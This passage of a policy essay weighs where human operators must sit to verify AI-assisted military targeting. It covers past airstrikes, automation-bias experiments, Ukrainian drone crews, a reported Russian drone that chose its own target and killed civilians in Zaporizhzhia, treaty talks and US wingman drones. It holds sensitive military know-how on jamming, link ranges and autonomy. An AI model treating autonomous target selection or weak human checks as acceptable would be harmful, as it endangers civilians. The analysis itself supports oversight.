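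An older Palantir tool has a similar limit. It searches for schools, hospitals and homes within a chosen distance of a target, using lists that the customer selects and that always include the military's No Strike List of civilian sites. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that this list can be out of date, so Palantir sees potential in adding mobile phone locations, or photographs from social media and aid groups. Even with these additions, the tool would find a school only if one of its sources contained it.

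### What a closer observer could have corrected

| Strike | Failures that a closer observer could have corrected | Failures that closeness would not have corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan | Poor view of ages, clothing and weapons; a dawn prayer taken as a sign of the Taliban | The screeners' doubts lost on the way to the captain; a crew that expected to find a threat |
| Kabul | No knowledge of what the containers held or who worked at the places the car visited | Confirmation bias; poor communication; pressure to stop a second bombing |
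| Minab | The building's current use, though a recent satellite image also showed it | An outdated record; a correction in an unconnected system; overridden warnings; more than 1,000 targets in a day |

Uruzgan is the strongest case for sending someone closer, but the helicopter crews were already much closer than anyone in Nevada. They fired because others had told them that the convoy was hostile. Sending an operator closer adds little if the operator relies on someone else's identification of the target. The crews might have helped more if they had made a slow pass and reported what they saw before anyone asked them to attack, though in a real ambush this would have exposed them to fire.

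In Kabul, an American on the street would have risked capture or death. A local contact, or a call to the charity whose office the car visited, could have provided much of the same information more safely. But the strike cell would first have had to ask whose office it was, and a team that already believes it is watching a bomber on a screen has little reason to ask.

The Minab strike gives almost no reason to send anyone closer. In the break-even formula, Δ*d* is close to zero if the remote operator looks at a recent image, because that image already shows the school. Only operators who don't check a recent image would do better by going there, and getting them to check one is easier than sending them.

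Remote checks can also produce harmful false vetoes. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, complains that US forces at first needed a four-star general's approval for every bomb. He says the restrictions made them miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. Nobody can answer that, but it is a fair question about any approval system. He also recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approval of a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. A delay that long can let a mobile target escape, and it makes the record of a fixed site more likely to be out of date.

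### Experiments on following a machine's identification

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, described as more or less competent, and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it. The bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. The difficulty of the task, participants' own confidence and the adviser's described competence also influenced their decisions.

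A short introduction to AI might therefore leave soldiers more inclined to follow it than no introduction. The participants were members of the public who identified aircraft in a survey, so the result may not apply to trained crews. But it fits John Hawley's advice that Patriot crews should practise difficult cases.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) used a task closer to a drone strike. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, even though the researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to not much better than chance. But they were relying on a brief memory of an image,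 so they had good reason to doubt themselves. An operator who can replay the video should find it easier to stand by their decision when an AI disagrees.

A common suggestion is to have operators commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found some support for this in a simulated criminal-justice task, where mistaken AI advice reduced accuracy more when people received it before judging for themselves. But Holbrook's participants had already answered when the robot spoke, and most of them still changed their answers to match the robot's. Recording the operator's first answer may therefore be most useful if, when the machine disagrees, the target goes to another person who hears neither opinion.

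These experiments test whether people accept a wrong suggestion. Officials describe a problem at Minab that is closer to one Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* They gave 80 students a simulated flying task, and half had an automated aid that pointed out events needing a response. When the aid failed to mention an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same events without an aid. Both groups had instruments that showed what was happening, but the students with the aid had stopped checking them as carefully, much as Central Command's staff reportedly left the search for stale records to Maven.

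Such an aid can still be worth having if it catches many problems that people would miss. A test has to measure the person and the aid together, including on errors that the aid misses. A supervisor can do this during routine work by adding known mistakes to the list of proposed targets, well before any weapon is ready, and counting how many the operators stop.

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognize a wrong recommendation and intervene in time. Planting errors among the recommendations would directly measure whether supervisors can do so.

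### Psychological harm to remote operators

A remote operator is safe from enemy fire but may watch a person for hours, see the missile hit and then have to count the bodies. Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators for signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 4.3% reported symptoms severe enough to meet the diagnostic criteria. That is lower than the 10–18% they cite for military personnel returning from deployment, but higher than the rate in drone operators' medical records, which was less than 1%. The gap between the survey and the records suggests that many affected operators had not sought treatment, perhaps for fear of losing permission to fly.

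Pilots of crewed aircraft are a closer comparison. Otto and Webber (2013) examined the medical records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. The drone pilots had higher rates of mental health problems, including PTSD, but the difference was no longer significant after Otto and Webber adjusted for age, number of deployments, length of service and earlier mental health problems. Because the study used only medical records, it would miss any harm that both groups hid from doctors.

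On these figures, remote operators do risk psychological harm, but that is no reason to move them closer, where they could suffer the same harm and face physical danger too. It is a better reason to improve their working conditions. In Air Force surveys, drone crews often named long hours, shift work and too few staff among their main sources of stress. Hiring more crews would reduce that stress and also leave each operator more alert.

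PTSD questionnaires may miss moral injury, which is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. It can occur without fear for one's own life. An operator could suffer it after approving a strike like the one in Kabul, or after refusing a strike and watching friendly soldiers die. Moral injury is not a formal diagnosis, so researchers measure it in different ways and the rates they report are hard to compare.

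In *'Never look at the face'*, Terajima (2026) reports interviews with six former Ukrainian drone pilots. They chose and attacked targets themselves, so they were not checking an AI system. Many such pilots work within reach of Russian weapons. Several of the six found killing through a screen easier than infantry combat. Serhii, 26, said the screen spared him the smell of corpses and the screams of the dying. He believes he killed about 130 people, and sometimes compares that number with the 300 to 400 who live in his home village. Mariia, 28, called killing Russian soldiers "a joy" and described the excitement as a way of protecting herself.

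Six people are too few to estimate a rate, and the effects may not have appeared yet. Peter Lee, a professor at the University of Portsmouth who has studied British drone crews, told Terajima that trauma can affect pilots years later. One of the six, Dmytro Havinskyi, compared remembering a kill to remembering a frightening film and said he was fine the next day, but he also felt that something stayed with him.

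Havinskyi's main rule was never to look at a target's face. That may protect a pilot, but it is a bad habit for anyone who has to verify a target, since a face can show that the person is a child or is trying to surrender. If operators cope by looking less closely, the psychological strain of the work also makes the check less reliable.

Commanders could have someone else review the footage after a strike, so that the operator who verified the target does not have to study the bodies. The operator would still need to hear the result to learn which of their judgements were wrong. Dividing the work before the strike is riskier. If one person studies the target and another decides whether to fire, the first person's doubts may not reach the second, as happened at Uruzgan.

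## Drone crews in Ukraine: from the front line to the rear

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian drone crews have moved towards the front and then, where they could, away from it, mostly for reasons to do with radio. In most of their attacks, a person finds the target and steers the drone onto it, so there is no AI decision to check. Their experience is still relevant because anyone supervising an AI-guided drone needs the same kind of link and has to work from the same kinds of place. Some drones now carry software that finishes an attack, and Ukrainian investigators say that at least one Russian type chooses its own targets.

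### How jamming drew crews forward

In the first months of the invasion, drone pilots could fly from miles behind the front. By 2023 Russia had moved many of its jammers close to the line, and Business Insider, citing BBC interviews with operators, reported that Ukrainian pilots were moving closer in response. Jammers drown out the pilot's signal, which weakens with distance, so a pilot who moves closer is more likely to keep control of the drone but also comes within range of artillery.

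Moving closer to the front gave pilots a steadier picture, but it still came from the drone's camera. Like the Patriot crews, they took on much of the danger of close-range operation and gained little extra information.

Each army hunts the other's drone pilots because they are scarce. An experienced pilot who survives can fly many attacks. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) says, "It's easy to replace a drone, but it's hard to replace a drone pilot."

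The Russian unit best known for this is Rubicon, which the defence minister set up in August 2024. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), its detachments typically attack drone teams and supplies some distance behind the front. RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops* adds that Rubicon specializes in radio reconnaissance, which helps it find drones and their pilots. A pilot's control signal can therefore reveal the pilot's position. A Financial Times report, relayed by prm.ua's *The superiority of Ukrainian drones is under threat*, says that Rubicon can detect operators up to 10 kilometres from the front.

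In July 2025 Kyrylo Veres, who commands the Ukrainian drone unit K-2, said of Rubicon, "Let's hope they don't scale up." Rubicon grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, although the Foreign Policy Research Institute says it lowered its standards to do so. Ukraine also hunts Rubicon's pilots. Gwara Media reported that Dmytro Batinov, a Ukrainian official responsible for unmanned systems, told a radio station he "wouldn't demonize" such a small unit.

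Forward crews face danger from infantry as well as drones. For *‘In war you can’t start over’*, Ward interviewed three Ukrainian servicewomen who fly drones. One, Kateryna Avdieieva, sometimes worked about a kilometre from enemy lines, and the crew that relieved hers at one position got into a firefight with Russian infantry. Wounds are also harder to survive there. The Cipher Brief reports that evacuating a wounded soldier takes 24 to 72 hours, and mentions a man who lost a leg to a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat.

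### The brigade that lost "up to 70%" of its operators

Accounts of Rubicon often repeat that one Ukrainian brigade lost 70% of its drone operators in a week. The claim goes back at least to September 2025, when the military analyst Rob Lee told RFE/RL that a brigade had reported losing "up to" 70% in one location. The RFE/RL article doesn't name the brigade or the place, or give the number of operators. "Losing" might mean killed, wounded or otherwise out of action.

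The same month, DroneXL (2025) left out "up to" and wrote that the brigade had lost "a staggering 70%" of its pilots. The Cipher Brief later included "up to" but gave no source. All of these accounts appear to rest on one unnamed brigade's report, which one analyst passed on.

The figure may well be true, but it cannot describe an ordinary week. At that rate, without replacements, fewer than one operator in a hundred would be left after four weeks. The figure may also cover only a few people. If the brigade had ten operators at that location, seven losses would produce it.

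A battalion commander in Ukraine's 93rd Brigade gave CNN a more specific account. He said that after Rubicon joined the Russian brigades near Kostiantynivka in the summer of 2025, his unit lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment within a week. These were equipment losses, but a crew without antennas can't fly. The two accounts are decent evidence that Rubicon could put a unit's drone crews out of action in days. Neither gives a typical chance of death per attack, which is required to use the break-even formula.

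### Four arrangements compared

Published reporting describes four ways to operate an attack drone, with or without control. The table has two rows for onboard software because whether a person chose the target is a very important difference.

| Arrangement | Where the operator works | Who is in danger | Last moment at which a person can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range radio | Often within a few kilometres of enemy lines | The whole crew, whose signal can reveal its position | When the signal fails, which may be well before impact |
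| Fibre-optic cable | Within the cable's reach, about 25 km on some drones | The whole crew, especially on the way to its position | Just before impact, unless the cable or its connection fails |
| Satellite link | Up to hundreds of kilometres away | Mostly the launch team near the front | Just before impact, if the link holds |
| Software holds a target that a person chose | At the other end of any of these links | The same people as for that link | When the operator locks on, or later if the link survives |
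| Software chooses the target | Nobody needs to stay in contact | The launch team | At launch, if the drone has no link |

A drone can lose its radio signal when it flies low, as well as when someone jams it. Pulitzer Center's *Killzone Donbas* (2025) describes two Russian soldiers hiding in a pipe, where a radio-controlled drone could not follow because it would have had to fly too low. A radio pilot's view can therefore be worst in the last seconds before impact, when the target is largest on the screen.

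A fibre-optic drone trails a cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so jamming has no effect on it and the enemy can't track it by its signal. A pilot with such a drone flew into the pipe, saw the two soldiers and hit them. If they had been villagers, he would probably have seen that too, and could still have turned away. A cable is probably the best of these links for telling a right target from a wrong one at the last moment. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

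But the pilot has to get within the cable's reach. By late 2025, crews of the 68th Brigade were setting out almost a day before their shift. They drove as far as was safe, loaded their equipment onto a small ground robot and walked the last 5 to 12 kilometres, which could take from a few hours to three days. The cable makes crews harder to find only while they are flying drones, so it doesn't protect them on the journey. Longer shifts would reduce the travel risk per attack but leave pilots more tired.

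Having to carry everything in may also affect how readily a crew calls off an attack. A crew that walked for two days with a few drones and can't get more might be choosier before launch and more reluctant to turn a drone away from a doubtful target afterwards. The low price of a one-way attack drone, which The Cipher Brief puts at as little as $400, should otherwise make it easy to give one up.

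The time a crew takes depends on the weapon as well as the distance. In The Times' *Inside Ukraine's deadly drone war*, the crews of large bomber drones follow precise instructions before releasing a bomb, while the crews of small one-way drones hurriedly shout directions as the drone dives at a soldier. A bomber can circle while its crew argues, but the pilot of a one-way drone has less time to reconsider because the battery is draining.

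### K-2's control room, and the people who stay near the front

K-2 flies its midrange drones from an ordinary-looking office in the Kharkiv region, where the pilots wear civilian clothes. According to the Associated Press, a separate unit launches the aircraft from hidden sites near the front, more than 200 kilometres away. The pilots then take control by satellite and fly them for up to four hours, reaching more than 100 kilometres behind Russian lines, to look for vehicles on the supply roads. The agency reports 800 launches in May 2026 and 650 hits on intended targets. It doesn't say who counted, but the figures presumably come from the brigade.

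Pilots can check a target better from an office than from a dugout under attack, because nobody is shelling them and a colleague can look at the same screen. Some are also searching the towns that Russia's invasion drove them from, along streets they know from childhood. Even from far away, they have the kind of local knowledge that the soldier beside the white van had from being there, though theirs may be several years out of date.

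These crews have a poorer view. At night the drones send grainy thermal images, which must make it hard to tell an army fuel truck from a civilian one. A better camera would help, but moving the pilot to the front would not, because the truck would still be 100 kilometres behind Russian lines. Δ*d* in the break-even formula is therefore close to zero, and there is no reason to accept the added danger.

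The pilots' ability to stop an attack also depends on a private company, SpaceX. Early in 2026 it cut off the Russian forces that had been using its Starlink satellites without authorization, which disrupted their drones. Ukraine's midrange campaign grew rapidly afterwards. Pharaon, a 20-year-old K-2 pilot, said that eight in ten flights now succeed, up from two in ten a few months earlier. Russia has been trying to jam Starlink over the front, so far with limited effect. If jamming or a decision by SpaceX cut the link during a dive, the pilot could no longer call off the attack.

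Other people still work where the pilots used to be. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, relayed an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for an unmanned-systems regiment. He said a satellite link lets pilots work anywhere with a stable internet connection, but someone still has to fit the explosives and carry the drone out of the bunker. Wild Hornets, whose interceptor drones a pilot can fly from hundreds of kilometres away, told reporters that ground troops still transport and prepare the drones.

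*Killzone Donbas* describes a flight in which a large satellite-linked drone carried supplies to infantry. The pilot, who was far from the danger zone, complained over the video stream that the load was too heavy. The two soldiers who had strapped the load on were inside the zone. They later drove out in the dark in a pickup that got stuck in mud and then broke down just past the most dangerous stretch of road. Drone strikes had destroyed fourteen of their unit's vehicles in a short time, including, one of the soldiers said, all the good ones.

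Moving the pilot to the rear removes more danger if the launchers also leave soon after launch. In an invented example, a radio-controlled attack keeps a crew of three near the front for five hours, or 15 person-hours. If the pilot moves to the rear and the other two stay for the whole flight, the total falls to 10. If they launch the drone and leave within an hour, it falls to 2 at most. K-2's 800 launches came to about 26 a day, so its launchers may have had little time to leave between flights. One of them told the Associated Press that things had become a little quieter as enemy pressure eased.

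The people who launch the drones verify nothing, so they are not operators in the sense used here. Counting only operators' casualties would therefore make it seem that satellite control had removed nearly all the danger. Assessments of such a design should count the people it needs near the front as well as those it moves away.

Ground robots may eventually take over launching drones, but they are not yet common in that role, though Ukraine uses them widely for other work. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that they had carried out more than 22,000 front-line missions in three months, and counted each as a life saved. That overstates the number of lives saved, because most soldiers sent on those missions would presumably have survived, but even a small share of 22,000 is many people.

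Where pilots still depend on radio, Zhluktenko said, units try to move them back even if this reduces what they can do, because they value their people. He called this a very difficult balance and gave no figures. A pilot who moves back five kilometres loses about five kilometres of reach into enemy territory. This need not make any check on targets worse, because the pilot can't mistakenly hit something out of range, but it can leave the infantry less protected. Avdieieva remembered flights over the town of Vovchansk in which her crew directed artillery onto Russian armoured vehicles before they could attack Ukrainian soldiers. If a crew like hers moves back too far to see the vehicles coming, the infantry take on some of the danger that the crew avoids.

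### Software that holds a target and software that picks one

AI can also be used before a drone takes off. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, which people then validate. The Cipher Brief asks when such validation stops being a real check. That depends on staffing as well as volume. At a minute each, 12,000 checks take 200 hours, a normal week's work for five people. At ten minutes each, they take fifty people. If an army assigns only two tired analysts, the poor checking is a result of its own staffing decision. Analysts can do this work in the rear, because they would learn nothing more about the video by sitting closer to the front.

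The most common use of AI on the drone itself is what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* explains that an operator finds and designates a target, and software steers the drone for the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the link. Both armies now use this routinely. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for it from $150 and says it raises hit rates two to five times.

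In such an attack, the pilot decides earlier than when steering the drone all the way to the target. In tests that Ukraine's defence ministry ran in September 2026, a drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. At an illustrative speed of 90 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. If the link survives and the design allows it, the operator can still call off the attack during that time and so stays on the loop. If jamming cuts the link, the operator can no longer intervene. The target itself is unlikely to change in 20 seconds, but a bus could come alongside it.

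Last-mile software also protects crews. The link has to hold only until the operator locks onto the target, so the crew has less reason to move closer to the front for a stronger signal.

When software chooses the target, the operator sends the drone to an area to search for something that matches a category it was trained to recognize. Such a drone fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is almost the same as that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC points out that whoever launches such a weapon doesn't choose the specific target or even know what it will be.

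The line between the two can blur in flight. Suppose an operator locks on to a green truck, which passes behind a barn, and a different green truck comes out. If the software follows the second truck, no person chose that target. A designer can make the drone break off when it loses its target, which means more failed attacks, or let it look for the nearest match, which changes it, unannounced, from one type of weapon to the other.

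Official statements can also leave unclear whether a person or the drone selects the target. The Ukrainian ministry said that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of 2026, and that a human decides to use the technology. But that would also be true if someone switched on a drone that picks its own targets. A clearer statement would be that a person selects each target.

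### The Zaporizhzhia strike, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small fixed-wing Russian drone flew into the city of Zaporizhzhia in south-eastern Ukraine, along with about five others. None was transmitting. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One failed to get around a building near the station, hit the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and fatally wounded Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

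Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, investigated the attack for The New York Times. The evidence that no pilot was involved comes in several parts, from different people:

- Ukrainian air-defence commanders suspected autonomy because the drones carried small Nvidia computers and had no antennas for reaching an operator.
- Ukrainian specialists read the data on a computer from the attack, which was not encrypted. Officials said it held images of the terrain for navigation, and code showing what the drone had learned to recognize and attack, such as propane tanks.
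- Reporters photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its Jetson Orin, a consumer product that it says it does not sell in Russia. This confirms the hardware but not what the software did.
- Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

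The central finding, that software chose the target, therefore depends mainly on Ukrainian officials and specialists. Ukraine is a party to the war, but the drone's missing antennas support their account. But a drone without a link can still fly to fixed coordinates, so the strongest evidence is the code, and it would help if a laboratory outside Ukraine examined it. That the drone picked the propane tanks is inferred from what investigators know it could recognize, and Kramer writes only that it "most likely" did so.

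Accounts also differ on how much the operators decided. Hindustan Times writes that they designated no target, while Kramer writes that they programmed a particular petrol station. Both can be right if people chose the station and the software chose the object to hit there. Local air-defence officials say that Russia had been aiming these test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, and at military recruitment centres. If so, a person had already made the worst decision, to attack a civilian site, before the drone took off.

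A human check might have saved the three people, depending on the operator. An operator with a working video link might have steered around the building, and one who cared about the people nearby could have turned away. But an operator who wanted to blow up propane tanks next to a block of flats would probably have approved the attack, and a better pilot might have killed more people by hitting the tanks. Verification catches only what the operator considers an error, so it doesn't protect against an operator who means to hit a civilian target.

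Kramer also reports that some experts think weapons should in future be required to carry AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. That is a reasonable argument for software that breaks off an attack when it detects people. A person could still choose the target, and the software would serve only as a second check that could stop the attack. The drone at Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, apparently used its camera to find something to hit.

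Ukraine has also tested such weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, told The New York Times that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians, according to Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. He may be right, but a drone that sends nothing back can't show what it hit, so the evidence would have to come from another drone, a satellite or someone on the ground.

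### What a hit rate leaves out

K-2 recorded 650 hits from 800 launches, a hit rate of 81%. This rate measures how often the drones reached what the pilots aimed at, so a strike on a farmer's truck that the pilot mistook for an army truck counts as a hit. The other 150 launches might include drones that Russia shot down, drones that missed, and attacks that pilots rightly called off. If ten of the 650 targets had been civilian and the pilots had called off all ten attacks, the hit rate would have dropped to 80% even though verification had improved.

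A higher hit rate also makes identification errors more deadly. Suppose one in 100 chosen targets is wrong. Over 1,000 launches, a unit that hits 20% of its targets strikes two wrong ones, and a unit that hits 80% strikes eight. Pharaon described roughly this increase in hit rate at K-2. But a higher hit rate also means fewer misses, and a drone that misses still comes down somewhere, as the one in Zaporizhzhia did.

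Pilots also respond to what their unit counts. K-2's ten crews compete on a whiteboard, where the record is 17 hits in a row. Veres once phoned a crew that had missed a valuable target to ask whether they were drunk. Daryna, an interceptor pilot whom Ward interviewed, was too slow on her first shift and let a target get away into a building, and she has worked on her speed since. Pilots learn from all this to avoid misses and false vetoes. A pilot who calls off a doubtful attack presumably ends a streak of hits. Veres could easily add a column for attacks rightly called off.

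None of the hit figures from K-2, The Fourth Law or the ministry includes a rate of misidentified targets, so they can't show whether pilots in the rear identify targets better or worse than pilots at the front. An army could make that comparison by saving the video that radio, cable and satellite drones send to their pilots, and having reviewers judge the targets without knowing where the pilot sat. It would also need an independent way to find out what the targets really were, because reviewers looking at a blurred truck may make the same mistake as the pilot. A drone without a link leaves no video to review, so if it picks the wrong target, the only record may be in the wreckage on the enemy's side of the line.

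### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of possible rules but did not settle whether the rules would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The convention's review conference in Geneva that November was to decide the next step.

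Before the conference, on 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN committee for a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. At the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The proposals differed mainly in speed. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a plan by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries from different regions had asked for 25 days and a draft in 2027.

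Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Because the convention's members decide by consensus, a majority could not outvote them. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

Early on 21 November it gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, Anews reports, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Meanwhile, some governments are moving towards looser rules. British defence officials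 are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would not cover the drone at Zaporizhzhia if it was looking for propane tanks. The ban on unpredictable weapons might, depending on how the treaty defines "unpredictable". If neither ban applied, only the restrictions would, such as limits on using these weapons in towns. Any wording would be hard to enforce, because a drone that stays locked on a target chosen by a person can have the same body, camera and computer as one that chooses its own. Investigators could tell what the Zaporizhzhia drone did only because its software was unencrypted.

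The public demands of the ICRC and the campaigners concern the people these weapons might hit and do not mention operators' safety. Hindustan Times reported in October that the September text was still unpublished, so it was not publicly known whether the text covered the subject. The talks should cover operators' safety, because a rule about human control also indirectly governs where people have to be.

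A treaty requiring that a person be able to stop every attack until the moment of impact would rule out drones that keep their lock after jamming cuts the link. An army could comply by using satellites, if it had a supplier it trusted, or cable, which would require more crews to walk to forward positions. A rule that a person must choose each specific target would allow the drone to keep its lock, so crews could stay farther back and give up control only for the last few seconds. That seems a good trade for the crew's safety on an empty road behind the front, but a much worse one in a city, where someone could walk into the target area after the link is lost. A treaty could apply the stricter rule in towns and the looser one in open country, and armies that wanted to attack in towns would then need links that withstand jamming.

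## Drone wingmen: keeping the authorising pilot in the air nearby

Under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, the US Air Force wants to fly armed, jet-powered drones beside its fighters and have the fighter pilots direct them. Software flies the drones, and a person decides when they fire. If that person is in a fighter nearby, the radio link is short and hard to cut, but the pilot is within reach of enemy missiles and must also fly the fighter.

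According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), officials think a drone might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. An early plan for 1,000 drones assumed two for each of about 500 fighters. The first two models are Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. Sending one fighter with two drones instead of three fighters puts one pilot in danger rather than three.

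### What the pilot orders and what the software does

Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, expects pilots to manage the drones much as they lead a crewed formation. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes how this works on the MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics drone that stands in for the newer models in tests. The pilot tells the drone what to do, such as move to a certain point or start a coordinated manoeuvre. Software on the drone then works out how to fly it, using control rules that engineers have validated in advance.

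Early in the programme, officials were less precise about weapons. In DefenseScoop's *'Live, live, die'*, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel imagined a pilot telling a drone which potential targets to spare and which to destroy. He promised that no weapon would leave the aircraft without a person's consent, which puts the operator in the loop. At the same briefing, Major General Scott Jobe spoke of a human "on the loop", and then of one "in or on the loop", a difference that matters most when the pilot is too busy to answer.

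Later Air Force statements favour consent. In February 2026 the Air Force said that a human retains authority over weapons release "throughout development and testing", but left open what happens afterwards (DVIDS, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses*, 2026). In July it went further and promised that the drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*).

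In the same release, a general said that the drones can carry out the firing sequence themselves "within pilot-defined parameters". How much the pilot has checked depends on how broad those parameters may be, which the Air Force did not explain. If they are limited to one radar track, the pilot has checked a target, but if they could cover any hostile aircraft in an area, the pilot has approved a category and the software picks the target.

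New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* says a human gave the order to fire because a US protocol forbids autonomous weapon release. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 contains no such general ban, so the promise that a human will give the order is better understood as a policy for this programme, which the Air Force could later change.

### The July missile and the October flight

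On 15 July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a virtual target. According to Anduril's account, quoted in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026), the company's software received a target track, an operator ordered the attack, and the drone fired. New Atlas reports that the operator was on the ground, while the Air Force's release does not give the operator's location.

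The shot tested whether the drone would carry out a command, and the operator had no real aircraft to misidentify. La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026) notes that an Australian MQ-28 had destroyed a physical target with the same type of missile the previous December. That was a harder test of the weapon, but the target was a drone supplied for the test, so it was presumably easy to identify.

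In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight. The pilot gave high-level directives, and the drone's software carried them out in real time through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). F-22 pilots had already commanded an MQ-20 in October 2025 and February 2026, but the YFQ-44A is a model the Air Force is buying.

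The pilot directed one drone, half the number in the early plan. According to Airforce Technology, the Air Force did not disclose the specific manoeuvres, the simulated tasks or details of the software. Reports of the announcement also omit how far apart the aircraft were, whether anyone tried to jam the link, and whether the pilot had to approve or refuse a simulated shot.

Eight months earlier, one person on the ground had controlled a YFQ-42A through a four-hour mission, according to *Sidekick autonomy software guides YFQ-42A test mission for CCA program* (Oxford, 2026). The account comes from Collins Aerospace, which makes the drone's software. It suggests that these drones don't need a pilot in the air to direct them, at least on a test range. The argument for having one depends on what an enemy would do to the drone's link to the ground.

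### What a shorter link is worth

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued in September 2024 that armed drones must be under "tight control" and that this required line-of-sight communications. He said a drone that lost its link would return to base by default (Breaking Defense, 2024).

Line of sight reaches a long way between aircraft. A common approximation for the maximum distance in kilometres, with both heights in metres, is

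distance ≈ 4.1 × (√height of one antenna + √height of the other)

Two aircraft flying at 10,000 metres can therefore be about 820 kilometres apart. A ground antenna ten metres high can reach a drone flying at 10,000 metres from about 420 kilometres away, but a drone at 500 metres from only about 105 kilometres. An operator in a larger aircraft 200 kilometres behind the drone would easily meet Kendall's requirement.

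Jamming is a better reason to stay close. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if the pilot's transmitter moves from 20 to 200 kilometres away, the drone receives a hundredth of the power. A jammer can then drown out the command with a hundredth of the power, or from ten times as far away. A larger aircraft can recover some of the lost signal with a stronger transmitter and a bigger antenna.

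The short link could instead end at another drone, which would fly 20 kilometres behind the first and relay commands from an operator much farther back. If the enemy shot down the relay, no crew would be lost. The longer link from the relay to the operator would still need protection, although the relay would be farther than the first drone from a jammer near the target.

Under Kendall's rule, a lost link stops both right and wrong shots, so a forward pilot mostly prevents needless cancellations. In an example with invented figures, 50 of 1,000 proposed shots are wrong. When the link works, an operator on the ground or in a fighter stops 60% of the wrong shots and 2% of the right ones. Jamming cuts the link to the ground station 30% of the time and the link to the fighter 5% of the time.

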